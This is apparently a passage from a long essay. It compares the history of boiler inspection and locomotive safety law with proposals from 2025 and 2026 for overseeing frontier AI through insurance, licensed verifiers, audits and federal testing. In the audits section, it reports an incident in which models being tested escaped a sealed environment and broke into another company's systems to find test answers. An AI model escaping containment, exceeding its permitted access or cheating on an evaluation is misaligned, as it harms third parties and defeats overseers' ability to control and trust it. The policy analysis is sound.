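Fitch gave two more reasons why boilers caused more casualties in America than in England. He thought the national spirit of "hustle" led people to build, install and run boilers in a hurry. He also said that American industry had grown and changed exceptionally fast, while English laws and working conditions were more stable. Rapid growth could well have put new boilers in the hands of people with little experience. "Hustle" is hard to measure, and Fitch gave no evidence that would separate its effects from those of weak laws or poor pay.

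### Why the ranking cannot isolate one cause

The United States had a capable private insurer, HSB, for decades and still had a very high explosion rate. The table does not separate the boilers HSB inspected from the rest, so it cannot be used to judge whether HSB's inspections failed. Germany's low rate may be due to compulsory inspection by engineers from owners' associations, but Germany also had early rules on approving boilers, and its trades and boiler attendants may have differed from those elsewhere.

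France required a yearly inspection from 1880 and Britain did not, yet their explosion rates were almost the same, and Britain's was lower by Bartrip's count. This makes it harder to argue that either law or insurance was decisive. French enforcement may have been too weak for the requirement to matter. British boilers might also have been safer still under a similar law.

With only four countries, a historian can make almost any explanation fit. A formula with four coefficients can match four explosion rates exactly, even if its factors have nothing to do with boilers. The countries differed in more than four relevant ways, including their laws, the coverage of private inspection, the share of inspections that were internal, the kinds of business using steam, the age of the boilers and the way officials counted accidents.

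Comparisons within a region would be more informative. Prussia inspected boilers from 1856 and Baden did not until 1866, so a historian could compare explosions in districts on either side of the border during those ten years. Alsace would allow another comparison, because Germany annexed it from France in 1871 and the same factories passed from one system to the other. The region still had its own boiler rules in 1926, after its return to France. If explosions there fell faster after 1871 than in nearby French departments, German law would be a plausible reason. The Franco-Prussian War and the inspection association that Mulhouse boiler owners founded in 1865 would both complicate the comparison.

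## State codes and locomotive inspection in the United States

HSB had been inspecting American factory boilers for about forty years before Massachusetts wrote detailed rules for building them, so the factory codes are a test of what law could add to private inspection. Insurers covered few locomotives, and Congress brought them under federal inspection in 1911. The railways are therefore a second test of federal law, after the steamboats, and one in which insurers played little part.

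### An insured boiler at Brockton

Shortly before 8 a.m. on 20 March 1905, a boiler exploded at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. About 400 people were at work, half of them in the part of the building that collapsed. Gas, naphtha and oil-soaked floors fed a fire that reached many trapped workers before rescuers could. The disaster killed 58 people and injured 117.

HSB was responsible for inspecting the boiler. According to *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905), published in HSB's own magazine, The Locomotive, an inspector first examined it in the maker's shop in October 1891. It passed a hydrostatic test there at 150 pounds per square inch, and its owners kept it insured and inspected from then on.

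An inspector last examined the inside of the boiler on 28 December 1904, less than twelve weeks before the explosion. He found no defects and pronounced the boiler safe. The New England Historical Society puts the internal inspection about a year before the explosion and an external one a month before. HSB's December date is probably right, because it is exact and the inspector testified at an inquest held only nine days after the disaster.

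The engineer does not seem to have been careless either. The historical society says he was running the boiler at 80 pounds, below its limit of 90. Investigators found the fusible plug intact, so the water had not run low.

The fault was a hidden crack in a lap seam, a joint made by riveting overlapping edges of plate together, as in the boiler that exploded at Rochester in 1897. The overlap keeps the shell from being perfectly round, so steam pressure slightly bends the metal beside the joint each time the boiler heats up. This bending can start a crack between the plates, and the crack does not leak until it breaks through or reaches a rivet hole.

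Such a crack could go very deep before the boiler burst. The shell was 72 inches across and three-eighths of an inch thick, so the stress at 80 pounds of pressure was 80 × 36 / 0.375, or 7,680 pounds per square inch. The steel was supposed to withstand 60,000. If the load had spread evenly, a crack along the seam could have cut through seven-eighths of the plate before the rest gave way. Bending would have made the plate fail sooner, but the boiler's margin of strength still allowed a crack to grow for years.

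Most of the crack was probably there when the inspector climbed inside the boiler in December. The boiler apparently stood unused from that inspection until the day before it exploded, so steam pressure could not have deepened the crack in between. The Locomotive, however, argued there was no positive evidence that the crack existed in December.

Five boiler experts, two from the state and three from insurance companies, told the inquest that no known test could have found the crack. But a cold-water test at 135 pounds, one and a half times the boiler's limit, might have revealed it by splitting the seam without hurting anyone. Congress had required that margin for high-pressure steamboat boilers since 1852. However, the strain of heating may have opened the crack further on the last day, and a pressure test could slightly deepen a crack in a boiler that passed.

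The district attorney found no evidence of a crime, but he held "the man who devised this particular type of boiler" morally responsible. HSB had known about these cracks since before the Rochester explosion, but it could only advise boilermakers. If it had refused to insure lap-seam boilers, their owners could have gone to a competitor or done without insurance. Owners could not avoid a legal standard for new boilers in either of these ways.

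### From Massachusetts to a national code

Massachusetts already employed boiler inspectors and required fusible plugs in 1905, so the Brockton boiler was subject to some regulation, but the state had not yet set detailed standards for boiler construction. In December 1906 a boiler exploded at another shoe factory, in Lynn, and the governor demanded action.

ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* credits the society with assembling a five-person Board of Boiler Rules. The state legislature endorsed the board's short document, which set pressure limits, including 25 pounds per square inch for cast-iron systems, and covered plugs and rivets. A 1907 state law covered both the operation and inspection of boilers.

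Serious explosions continued. In December 1910 a boiler explosion killed 17 people at an ice company near Pittsfield, Massachusetts. A contemporary report reproduced in US Deadly Events' *1910 — Dec 29, Boiler explosion, Morewood Lake Ice Company* blamed a failed safety valve. The steam gauge reportedly showed 35 pounds when the real pressure was about 130. An inspector had reportedly passed the boiler that summer. If these details are right, the valve and the gauge both failed after the inspection, so better plates and seams would not have been enough to prevent the disaster.

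In 1911 Edward Meier, a boiler manufacturer, proposed that ASME write a code for the whole country. John Stevens, a former member of the Massachusetts board, chaired the committee that wrote it. Manufacturers, boiler users and government agencies took part, which gave the committee practical knowledge but also gave companies a say in rules that would bind them. The first edition, dated 1914, came out in 1915 and had 114 pages.

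Some engineers and company officials thought the code too complicated or too much like regulation. Some manufacturers opposed its pressure limits, and several railroad managers wanted different inspection requirements. The code also addressed the weakness exposed at Brockton by requiring butt joints on larger new boilers. In a butt joint, the edges of the plates meet and riveted straps cover them, so the shell stays round. An inspector can see what kind of joint a boiler has, but usually cannot tell whether the maker damaged the plate by hammering it cold, which HSB had blamed for the cracks.

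Insurers had attempted a national standard much earlier. Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years* says that HSB developed construction standards in the 1880s and that the American Boiler Manufacturers Association adopted them. Yet the maker of the Brockton boiler used lap seams in 1891, so the standards either allowed lap seams or did not bind him. ASME later honoured HSB for helping to lay the foundations of the 1914 code, so the insurer probably deserves some credit for whatever the code achieved.

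ASME could not force anyone to follow its code, so states and cities had to adopt it. By ASME's count, 49 of the 50 states have now done so by law. California let a commission write safety orders, and work began in 1914 with help from employers and workers in the affected industries. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Century Jurisdiction* explains that putting every detail in the statute would have made the rules inflexible, a fault that steamboat owners had complained about in the 1890s.

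### Engineers, states and insurers

If each state had adopted its own version of the code, a boiler that was legal in one state might have been illegal in the next. Railways had already had this problem with automatic couplers. Charles McChord was a member of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator. In his address *Prevention of Railroad Accidents* (1913), he complained that state coupler laws had made matters worse because the states chose different types, although the same cars ran everywhere.

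Boilers seldom crossed state lines once installed, but their makers sold them in many states. In June 1919 Carl Myers, Ohio's chief boiler inspector, began planning an organisation that would hold inspectors everywhere to the same qualifications. On 2 December he and six other chief inspectors founded the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors. The National Board quotes his 1921 description of its aims: "one code, one inspector, and one stamp". An inspector who found the stamp on a boiler from another state could accept that someone qualified had checked how it was built.

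ASME's committee wrote the technical rules. States and cities made them binding, decided who was qualified to inspect and could punish owners who disobeyed. Insurers' employees, who held state commissions, did much of the inspection.

In the 1943 edition of the code, ASME invited every state and city that had accepted any section to send a representative to a committee that met with the engineers who wrote the code. It referred questions about inspectors' qualifications to the state authorities. The National Board later gave insurance companies, which its *Bulletin* described as "authorized inspection agencies", a seat on its advisory committee alongside boilermakers, users and organised labour.

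A commissioned inspector still worked for a company that wanted to keep its customers. But the state could withdraw his commission, and his employer would have to pay if an insured boiler burst. The steamboat inspectors of 1838, who were paid $5 per inspection, had faced neither risk. An owner who disliked an insurer's findings could look for another insurer, but the new one had to apply the same code.

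This arrangement addressed two weaknesses of voluntary inspection: careless owners did not have to buy it, and insurers could not forbid dangerous designs. It did less to stop attendants from misusing boilers between inspections. Whether it prevented many explosions has to be judged from the accident rate.

### When American explosions began to fall

The commonly quoted figures do not show whether American boiler explosions began to fall before or after the codes. HSB's counts, reported by Scientific American and in *Steam*, cover part of the 1880s. The California department gives only round numbers for the early 1900s and cites no source.

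| Period | Explosions | Killed | Injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 170 | 259 | 555 |
| 1887 | 198 | 652 killed or badly hurt | Included in previous column |
| Early 1900s, per year (unproven) | 300 to 400 | 400 to 500 | 700 to 800 |

The California department also says there were about 13,000 to 14,000 serious boiler accidents a year in the early 1900s. Someone may have mistaken defects that inspectors found for accidents. HSB's inspectors found 15,116 dangerous defects in 1906, according to Fitch, and the total had probably been lower a few years earlier.

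Counts of boilers are no more reliable. Popular histories give 100,000 American boilers in 1890 and more than 2,000 explosions over the previous decade, without explaining who counted the boilers. That is about 20 explosions per 10,000 boilers a year, the same as Fressoz's rate for 1882 to 1892. Both rates may come from the same estimate, and if so, the match does not confirm it.

If the round numbers for the early 1900s are roughly right, explosions had about doubled since 1880. Explosions per boiler could still have fallen if the number of boilers had more than doubled. Total explosions were roughly level for about ten years up to the late 1880s, so if the number of boilers grew by 5 percent a year, explosions per boiler fell by nearly 40 percent, long before the codes.

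Fitch's 1916 paper is weak evidence that the main improvement came later. He still described American boiler casualties as worse than England's and expected statistics for the next decade to "tell a different story". He based this hope on workers' compensation laws, the efforts of liability insurers and more considerate employers. As a boiler underwriter, he would probably have noticed if explosions had already fallen sharply.

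HSB's inspection records suggest some improvement by 1920. In November 1889 its inspectors condemned 36 boilers after 3,552 full examinations, or about 1 percent. The California department's figures for 1920 are 1,139 uninsurable boilers in 393,900 internal inspections, or 0.3 percent, which would be a fall of about 70 percent. But 393,900 is so large that it may include external visits. If it does, the 1889 rate should be based on all 9,204 visits inspectors made that month. That rate is 0.4 percent, and the fall is only about a quarter. Both years' figures cover only boilers whose owners wanted insurance, and HSB may have changed its standards between 1889 and 1920.

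Even a complete series might not show a sudden drop after the codes, because construction rules mainly affect new boilers. Suppose boilers last 25 years, so owners replace 4 percent each year, and boilers built to the code explode half as often. After ten years, 40 percent of boilers would meet the code, but the overall explosion rate would fall by only 20 percent. The steamboat law of 1852 could work faster because it changed how inspectors and crews treated boilers already in use.

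Other things were changing at the same time. Fitch reported that factories were replacing two or three boilers with a single large one, and that electricity was spreading, though it had not yet had much effect on boiler insurance. A factory that bought its power from a central station no longer needed a boiler to run its machinery. Both changes could have reduced the number of explosions without making any boiler safer. Compensation laws also made accidents more expensive for employers.

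A better test would compare states that adopted the rules at different dates. The Locomotive numbered explosions and gave their locations, so a historian could compare Massachusetts after 1907 with nearby states that had not yet adopted rules. The main difficulty would be counting boilers in the states that did not inspect them. If the construction rules were responsible for the decline, explosions from burst seams should also have fallen more than those from low water or blocked valves.

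### Federal inspectors reach the railways

Railways provide better figures. Fitch said locomotive boilers were mostly uninsured even though their accident record was very bad, so insurers can have contributed little to any improvement. But railway companies had their own shops and inspectors, and the new law relied on them.

An act that Congress passed in February 1911 required each railway to submit its inspection rules to the Interstate Commerce Commission. Once approved, the rules became binding. The railway's employees carried out the inspections, and the company had to file sworn reports of what they found and how it had repaired any defects.

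Fifty federal district inspectors, hired by competitive examination at $1,800 a year, checked this work. The country had about 60,000 steam locomotives in 1931. If the number was similar in 1911, each inspector was responsible for about 1,200 and could not have examined them all often. The act therefore made it each inspector's "first duty" to see that the railways inspected and repaired their own engines.

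If an inspector found an unsafe boiler, he could order it out of service by written notice. The railway could appeal to the chief inspector and then to the commission, but the engine had to stay idle during the appeal. Each violation carried a penalty of $100. That was small for a large railway, so losing the use of an engine was probably the stronger threat.

The act also required railways to report boiler accidents that killed or seriously injured anyone, and to preserve the broken parts where practicable. Lawyers could not use the government's accident reports in suits for damages. McChord said that under an earlier law on collisions and derailments, railway officials had often withheld facts that might hurt their companies in court.

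### What happened after 1911

The bureau's chief inspector, John Hall, reviewed its first 25 years in a report printed in Boiler Maker and Plate Fabricator's *1937 Outlook Bright for Boiler and Plate Fabricating Industries* (1937). His accident figures include failures of boiler fittings as well as explosions. The last column gives accidents divided by the number of steam locomotives reported that year.

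| Year to 30 June | Boiler accidents | Killed | Injured | Accidents per 10,000 locomotives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1912 | 856 | 91 | 1,005 | – |
| 1915 | 424 | 13 | 467 | – |
| 1931 | 91 | 15 | 122 | 15.0 |
| 1932 | 43 | 8 | 46 | 7.3 |
| 1933 | 53 | 3 | 55 | 9.3 |
| 1934 | 63 | 4 | 77 | 11.6 |
| 1935 | 68 | 24 | 119 | 13.3 |
| 1936 | 75 | 10 | 80 | 15.2 |

Accidents halved in the first three years of reporting, and by 1936 they were 91 percent below their 1912 level. The drop between 1912 and 1915 was far too large to be chance and too quick for new locomotives to explain most of it.

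In the first year, inspectors ordered 3,377 locomotives out of service for repairs, and railways permanently withdrew another 698. Railways also had to lower the pressure on 699 engines, strengthen the seams on 327, and raise the lowest reading of the water glass on 992. The glass needs to be high enough to warn the crew before the water drops below the crown sheet, the metal roof of the firebox. An uncovered crown sheet can overheat and give way, blasting steam into the cab.

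But the 1912 figures can't be compared with earlier casualties, because Hall acknowledged that no authentic record of those existed. The figures may also understate the law's benefit, since they cover its first year in force. Railways may already have improved their engines by then, and they may have missed some accidents while they were learning the reporting rules.

On 18 March 1912, a Southern Pacific locomotive exploded at San Antonio, Texas, as workers were firing it up after months out of service. WikiTree's *Southern Pacific Locomotive* gives estimates of 26 to 40 deaths. Hall's report counts only 27 deaths in all three boiler-shell explosions that year, so either the lower estimate is about right or the official count was incomplete.

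Hall's estimate of lives saved depends heavily on the San Antonio disaster. Boiler failures killed 717 people in the bureau's first 25 years. Hall calculated that 2,275 would have died if deaths had continued at the 1912 level, a difference of 1,558. This assumes that a disaster like San Antonio would have happened every year. Excluding its 26 deaths lowers the baseline to 65 a year, or 1,625 over 25 years, and the actual toll to 691, so the difference falls to 934. Even that figure assumes that nothing except the law would have made locomotives safer.

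Deaths from overheated fireboxes are a better measure because San Antonio does not affect them. Failures of crown sheets and fireboxes killed 54 people in the first year, while crown-sheet failures killed 21 in 1935 and 8 in 1936. The decline is still large, but the difference between 1935 and 1936 is a reason not to rely on any single year.

Other causes could explain some of the early improvement. In 1908 Congress had made it easier for injured railway workers to sue their employers. McChord described "safety first" committees spreading through the major railways by 1913, although he also thought the boiler law had already improved maintenance. He worked for the agency that enforced the law and admitted that it was too soon for statistics. Fitch had less reason to praise the government, and by 1916 he too had noticed a decline in locomotive explosions after the federal rules.

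### Repairs, strikes and the Depression

Hall wrote that railways concentrated on boilers after 1911 and neglected the rest of the locomotive, so accidents from other parts increased. The figures for boilers alone therefore exaggerate how much safer locomotives became in the first few years. Congress extended the act to the whole locomotive in 1915 after railway workers complained.

The rules for the other parts were almost identical to those that more than 170 railways had already certified as in force on their own lines. Hall said the railways had put off repairs when they were inconvenient, and he recalled hearing "That's good enough" and "We will get that next trip". Federal inspectors made the railways follow their own rules rather than a new, safer method of maintaining engines.

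This fits the findings of *Running Out of Steam* (Aldrich, 2007), which used published and unpublished records to assess the bureau's claims. Aldrich concludes that the bureau sharply reduced locomotive defects through the 1920s, partly by easing agency problems, in which employees do not act as their employer would want. For instance, a railway's directors might want sound engines, while a foreman worried more about getting the next train out on time. Aldrich also finds that the bureau won the railways' cooperation by stressing how inspection benefited them.

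The later figures cover all parts of steam locomotives:

| Year to 30 June | Accidents | Killed | Injured | Inspected locomotives with defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1917 | 616 | 62 | 721 | – |
| 1923 | 1,348 | 72 | 1,560 | 65% |
| 1929 | 356 | 19 | 390 | 21% |
| 1932 | 145 | 9 | 156 | 8% |
| 1936 | 209 | 16 | 215 | 12% |

Accidents more than doubled between 1917 and 1923, even though the law was in force throughout. Wartime traffic had worn out equipment, and in July 1922, at the start of the 1923 reporting year, locomotive repair workers struck nationwide. Inspectors ordered 7,075 engines out of service that year, but they could not replace the striking mechanics. Some of the improvement that followed was therefore a recovery from an unusually bad year.

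Accidents in 1929 were 42 percent below their 1917 level. Recovery alone does not explain that drop, and the Depression had not yet begun. Between 1923 and 1929, the share of inspected locomotives with defects fell by about two thirds and accidents fell by nearly three quarters. Better maintenance is a likely reason for both, though railways were also buying newer engines. Aldrich's statistical model for 1923 to 1932 supports the bureau's claim to have improved safety, but suggests that the gains came at a high cost.

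Boiler accidents per locomotive doubled in the four years after 1932, returning to their 1931 level. The 1932 low was partly due to the Depression, since idle engines were counted as locomotives but were unlikely to explode. Accidents rose as traffic recovered, but the share of inspected engines with defects also rose, from 8 to 12 percent, so heavier traffic may not be the whole explanation.

In 1936 crown-sheet failures still caused half of all deaths from locomotive failures. Federal inspectors could make railways repair gauges and pumps, but the crew had to keep enough water over the firebox on every trip.

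## Private and public proposals for overseeing frontier AI

Congress has never passed a general law on frontier AI. As of early December 2026, American developers work under a handful of state laws, promises they made at the White House, and whatever terms their customers and insurers set. Nearly all proposals for change mix private and public oversight, though people usually classify them as one or the other. Most of the private proposals need a law to license the inspectors or to make companies use them, and the best-known public one would let licensed private bodies do some of the testing.

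### Laws and promises in force

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. Illinois adopted a law in July that gives developers 72 hours to report such incidents, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

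Illinois and New York have also passed laws requiring frontier developers to obtain third-party audits. CSIS objects that auditors in both states need no licence and face no rules on independence, and that their findings have no legal effect. A developer could choose a lenient auditor, file the report and continue as before. This weakness is real, but CSIS had a reason to stress it. The nonprofit Fathom paid for the CSIS report and also devised the system of licensed verifiers that CSIS prefers.

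The European Union has gone further with its AI Act, which has applied to general-purpose models, the category that includes frontier AI, since August 2025. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the separate rules for high-risk uses until December 2027 and August 2028, but left the general-purpose rules in place. The largest fines under the act are €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The EU formally withdrew a proposed companion law on compensation in July 2025, so people harmed by AI in Europe still depend mostly on national law.

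On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord at the White House. Mascellino (2026) described it in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026) wrote more bluntly in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the companies were to press ahead, sound optimistic and police themselves. VandeHei and Allen (2026) noted in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that two months later there were still no new laws and no real enforcement.

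### Compulsory insurance for catastrophes

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues for requiring frontier developers to buy insurance. A developer could cause far more damage than it could pay for, so the threat of a lawsuit may not make it careful enough. Developers are also racing for market share, and a company that pays for safety research shares much of the benefit with its rivals. An insurer exposed to large losses could press developers to be more careful by charging more for bad practice, inspecting them, and refusing to cover the worst risks.

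Trout argues that ordinary business insurance would not do this, because customers and courts already punish most routine product failures. Trout instead wants a narrow mandate to insure against the catastrophes that standard policies exclude. A few major developers would buy this cover from one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual (an insurer owned by its policyholders). Because the members of a mutual help pay for each other's disasters, each has a reason to want the others inspected.

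The mandate would bar pure captives, which are insurers that a company sets up to insure only itself. A pure captive moves the loss from one part of the company to another, so no outsider gains a reason to check the company's work.

Developers would pay for this through their premiums. The insurer would choose the safety standard and decide what it needed to see before issuing a policy. A developer that fell short would pay more or lose its cover. If the law also forbade uninsured companies to operate, a refusal from the only insurer would amount to an order to stop. That would be great power for a private body, especially one owned by the companies it judges. Competing insurers would each have less power, but a developer refused by one could try another.

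Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Two research organisations, not AIUC, paid for the work, but an insurance mandate could benefit AI insurers.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has also called for compulsory insurance, on the model of nuclear power. CSIS thinks the comparison has limits, because the United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors in known places, all under one regulator, while businesses have built AI models into millions of processes. The objection has less force against Trout's version, which would insure only the few companies that make the models. But whoever drafted the policy would still have to decide which downstream losses were the developer's fault.

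### Licensed private verifiers

In 2023 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed what they called regulatory markets. Government would decide what outcomes it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods. Officials would supervise the regulators and take away the licence of any that did poor work. This would spare officials from writing technical rules for a technology that changes every few months.

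In 2025, Dean Ball, a policy writer now at the Foundation for American Innovation, proposed a voluntary version of Hadfield and Clark's compulsory scheme. A developer that chose to be certified by a government-authorised private body would gain protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models.

Fathom's version, the independent verification organization (IVO), is the closest to being put into practice. An IVO is a private body licensed by the government to check AI systems against a safety standard. Connecticut passed the first IVO law in June 2026. From July 2027, the state may license up to five IVOs for a pilot. The state will set the required outcomes, and the IVOs will write the technical criteria and check whether AI systems meet them. Participation is voluntary for companies, but courts will have to give a successful verification some weight as evidence. The University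 of Connecticut will evaluate the pilot and recommend whether to keep it.

A bill in Ohio, still in committee in August, would offer a much larger reward. Courts would presume that a verified company was not liable for harm of the kind the IVO had checked. To overcome the presumption, a victim would need clear and convincing evidence that the company had committed intentional misconduct, misled the IVO or hidden a risk it discovered later; carelessness alone would not be enough. The steamboat act of 1838 made the opposite presumption, treating an explosion as evidence of the owner's negligence. A California bill, SB 813, would also protect certified companies from some liability.

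The strictest IVO proposal is the Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft released in June 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would require frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to hire a licensed IVO within a year of the law's passage and undergo a check every six months after that. The IVO would see unredacted company material, judge whether the developer's safety framework was adequate and report any weakness. Each violation could cost up to $1 million per day.

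The draft would also block for three years state laws on developing AI models. CSIS thinks the developers' duties in Illinois and New York could be at risk, though the line between developing a model and using it is unsettled. If Congress were slow to set up the federal system, some developers might face fewer checks in the meantime than they do now.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers. Before the financial crisis of 2007–08, companies that issued bonds could shop among credit rating agencies for a generous rating, and Weil expects AI developers to do the same with verifiers. CSIS replies that IVOs would need a public licence, and that the Connecticut and Ohio measures bar their staff from working for the companies they check or owning shares in them. These rules would stop the most obvious conflicts of interest. But an IVO paid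 by developers could still lose business by being strict, so much would depend on how readily the government revoked licences.

### Audits with access to company secrets

An audit is worth little if auditors see only what the company chooses to show them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors examine models' inner workings, training methods, the use of computing power and records of company decisions, and that they interview staff. The auditors would then compare their findings with the company's own claims and policies, the law and industry best practice.

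The audits would cover how a company uses its models internally as well as the products it sells. CSIS recounts a July 2026 incident that supports this choice. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of some models, with their safeguards switched off, in what was meant to be a sealed environment. The models found an unknown flaw, reached the internet and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, looking for the answers to the test. An audit limited to OpenAI's public products would not have covered this testing.

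Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence they justify. At the first of four levels, roughly the best anyone does now, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the second, which the paper recommends as the near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors have more access and examine the whole company. Only the fourth would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company, and neither it nor the third is feasible yet.

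Audits can also go out of date within days, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Under the proposal, findings would lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a fresh review, and automated monitoring would cover the time between reviews.

Developers would probably pay for the audits at first, though the authors call for an urgent search for alternatives. They also want standard contracts that prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a body to oversee the auditors, like the one that oversees auditors of American public companies. Boards, executives and sometimes regulators would receive the full report, but an audit would have little force unless others acted on it, such as a government buyer that refused to deal with a company without a good audit.

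Many of the co-authors have a professional interest in more auditing. Miles Brundage leads AVERI, an institute that promotes auditing. Others work for AIUC, for Fathom, for the testing company UL Solutions, or for organisations that evaluate AI models. Weil is also a co-author. The paper notes that not all of its authors endorse every claim.

### A government power to stop training

On 30 November 2026, the chief executive of Anthropic published an outline for federal legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a general halt to AI development as neither feasible nor desirable, but wants it to go slowly enough for developers to handle the risks. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out the main provisions:

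- **Risk assessments:** A developer would have to complete one whenever it began training a new frontier model or started using one internally. It would also have to disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing:** Government agencies, or private organisations they license, would test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. The government could block a release, or even training and internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
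- **Embedded evaluators:** Outsiders would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- **A waiting period:** A much more capable model could not immediately help to build its successors. The aim is to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement.
- **Pace:** The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The power to block training distinguishes this outline from the private schemes. A company that failed an IVO's check in Connecticut would lose a legal advantage, but it could continue. Under Amodei's outline, officials could stop a dangerous model before anyone was hurt or a court found anyone liable. They would also have to define an unacceptable risk. Stanton reports that Amodei wants a set procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Such a procedure could take months, so the law would need to specify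 whether the company could use the model in the meantime. The 1911 locomotive act kept a condemned engine idle during an appeal.

Amodei's main argument for compulsory rules is that a single reckless company could endanger the public even if all the others behaved well. Anthropic's own conduct suggests that a company can do little alone. It has promised to wait 14 days after training a leading model before using it for research on more capable ones, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei suggests a legal wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei calls very substantial given that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

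The table compares the main proposals. Some entries are inferences, since several of the plans are only outlines.

| Proposal | Who pays for checks | Who sets the standard | What the checker sees | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory catastrophe insurance | The developer, through premiums | The insurer | Whatever the insurer demands before it issues a policy | Higher premiums or loss of cover |
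| Connecticut's IVO pilot | The company that wants verification | The state sets outcomes, the IVO sets criteria | Whatever the IVO's criteria require | No verification, so no help in court |
| Federal IVO draft | The developer | Federal law, with a review of the developer's own framework | Unredacted material, with protection for trade secrets | A report of the weakness, and fines for violations |
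| Frontier AI audits | Usually the developer | Law, best practice and the company's own policies | Models, records and staff | A report to the board and sometimes to regulators |
| Amodei's outline | Taxpayers if an agency tests, probably the developer if a licensed body does | Government | Roughly what an employee sees | Government may block release, use or training |

### Regulatory capture and the case against new rules

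David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. According to VandeHei and Allen, Sacks argues that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, especially if they make only one family of models, but that the many businesses building small custom models cannot.

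Sacks is partly right that compliance would burden smaller companies more. If it cost $10 million a year, it would take 2 percent of the revenue of a company earning $500 million, but only 0.1 percent for one earning $10 billion. A threshold like the one in the federal draft would answer much of his objection by exempting smaller developers entirely, but it would also leave some small models uncovered. Some safety advocates worry about those models too, because anyone can download and alter them until few safeguards are left.

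Sacks also argued in September that if the laboratories thought they should slow down, they could do so without the government's permission, as Bolt (2026) reported with approval in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*. Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a company can slow down a little on its own, but not that any company could sustain a long delay while its rivals kept going, which is the problem Amodei wants a law to solve.

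Some supporters of regulation share the suspicion of the companies. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump foolish for denying that AI needs regulation, but does not want to leave the design to Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic had sold shares to the public less than two weeks before Amodei's essay appeared, so its investors have a direct interest in the terms of any new law. That is a good reason for Congress to get technical advice from outside the industry. But we can't infer from it whether mandatory testing would make AI safer, since a rule can protect the public while also burdening a company's competitors.

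*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic, though the reception was warmer at other laboratories. On the same day, the founders of OpenAI called for shared limits on how capable AI may become, and for developers to be required to prove their safeguards before going further. Democrats, who will control both houses of Congress from January, have promised comprehensive AI legislation, but a professor of public affairs told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto it.

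### Insurers write AI out of their policies

Insurers are already changing the terms on which businesses can use AI, while legislators are still debating how to oversee it. Most business policies were written before generative AI became widespread and do not mention it. Insurers use the term "silent cover" for this situation, in which a policy may cover a loss that nobody considered when setting the price.

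Insurers now want the option of excluding damage involving AI from their policies. CSIS reports that state insurance commissioners have approved more than 80 percent of requests to do so, and that more than 60 insurers filed for exclusions in 2026. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed wording that would exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a business could lose its cover because the person suing it alleged that it used AI, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm.

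Insurers do not always use approved exclusions. AIG obtained the option but said it had no current plans to apply it. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about the insurability of AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted, since insurers were already paying some claims under existing policies. The number of filings is therefore better evidence of insurers' anxiety than of how many businesses have lost coverage.

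Insurers have good reason to be anxious. Claims and losses so far range from 812 Canadian dollars, for false information from an airline's chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, so nobody knows what a typical claim will cost. Insurers also struggle to see how customers actually use AI. And many customers may suffer losses at once, because three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of business deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026).

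The last problem is the hardest for an insurer to manage. Suppose it covers 1,000 businesses for $1 million each, and each has a 1 percent chance of a full claim in any year. The insurer expects 10 claims a year, or $10 million. If the claims are independent, it will face more than 20 in fewer than one year in 500. Now suppose that all the businesses use the same model, and that a defect harms all of them or none. The average cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer owes nothing in most years and $1 billion about once a century. A reserve of $50 million would almost certainly cover any year's claims in the first case, but the insurer would fail in the first bad year in the second.

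### Cover for users and cover for developers

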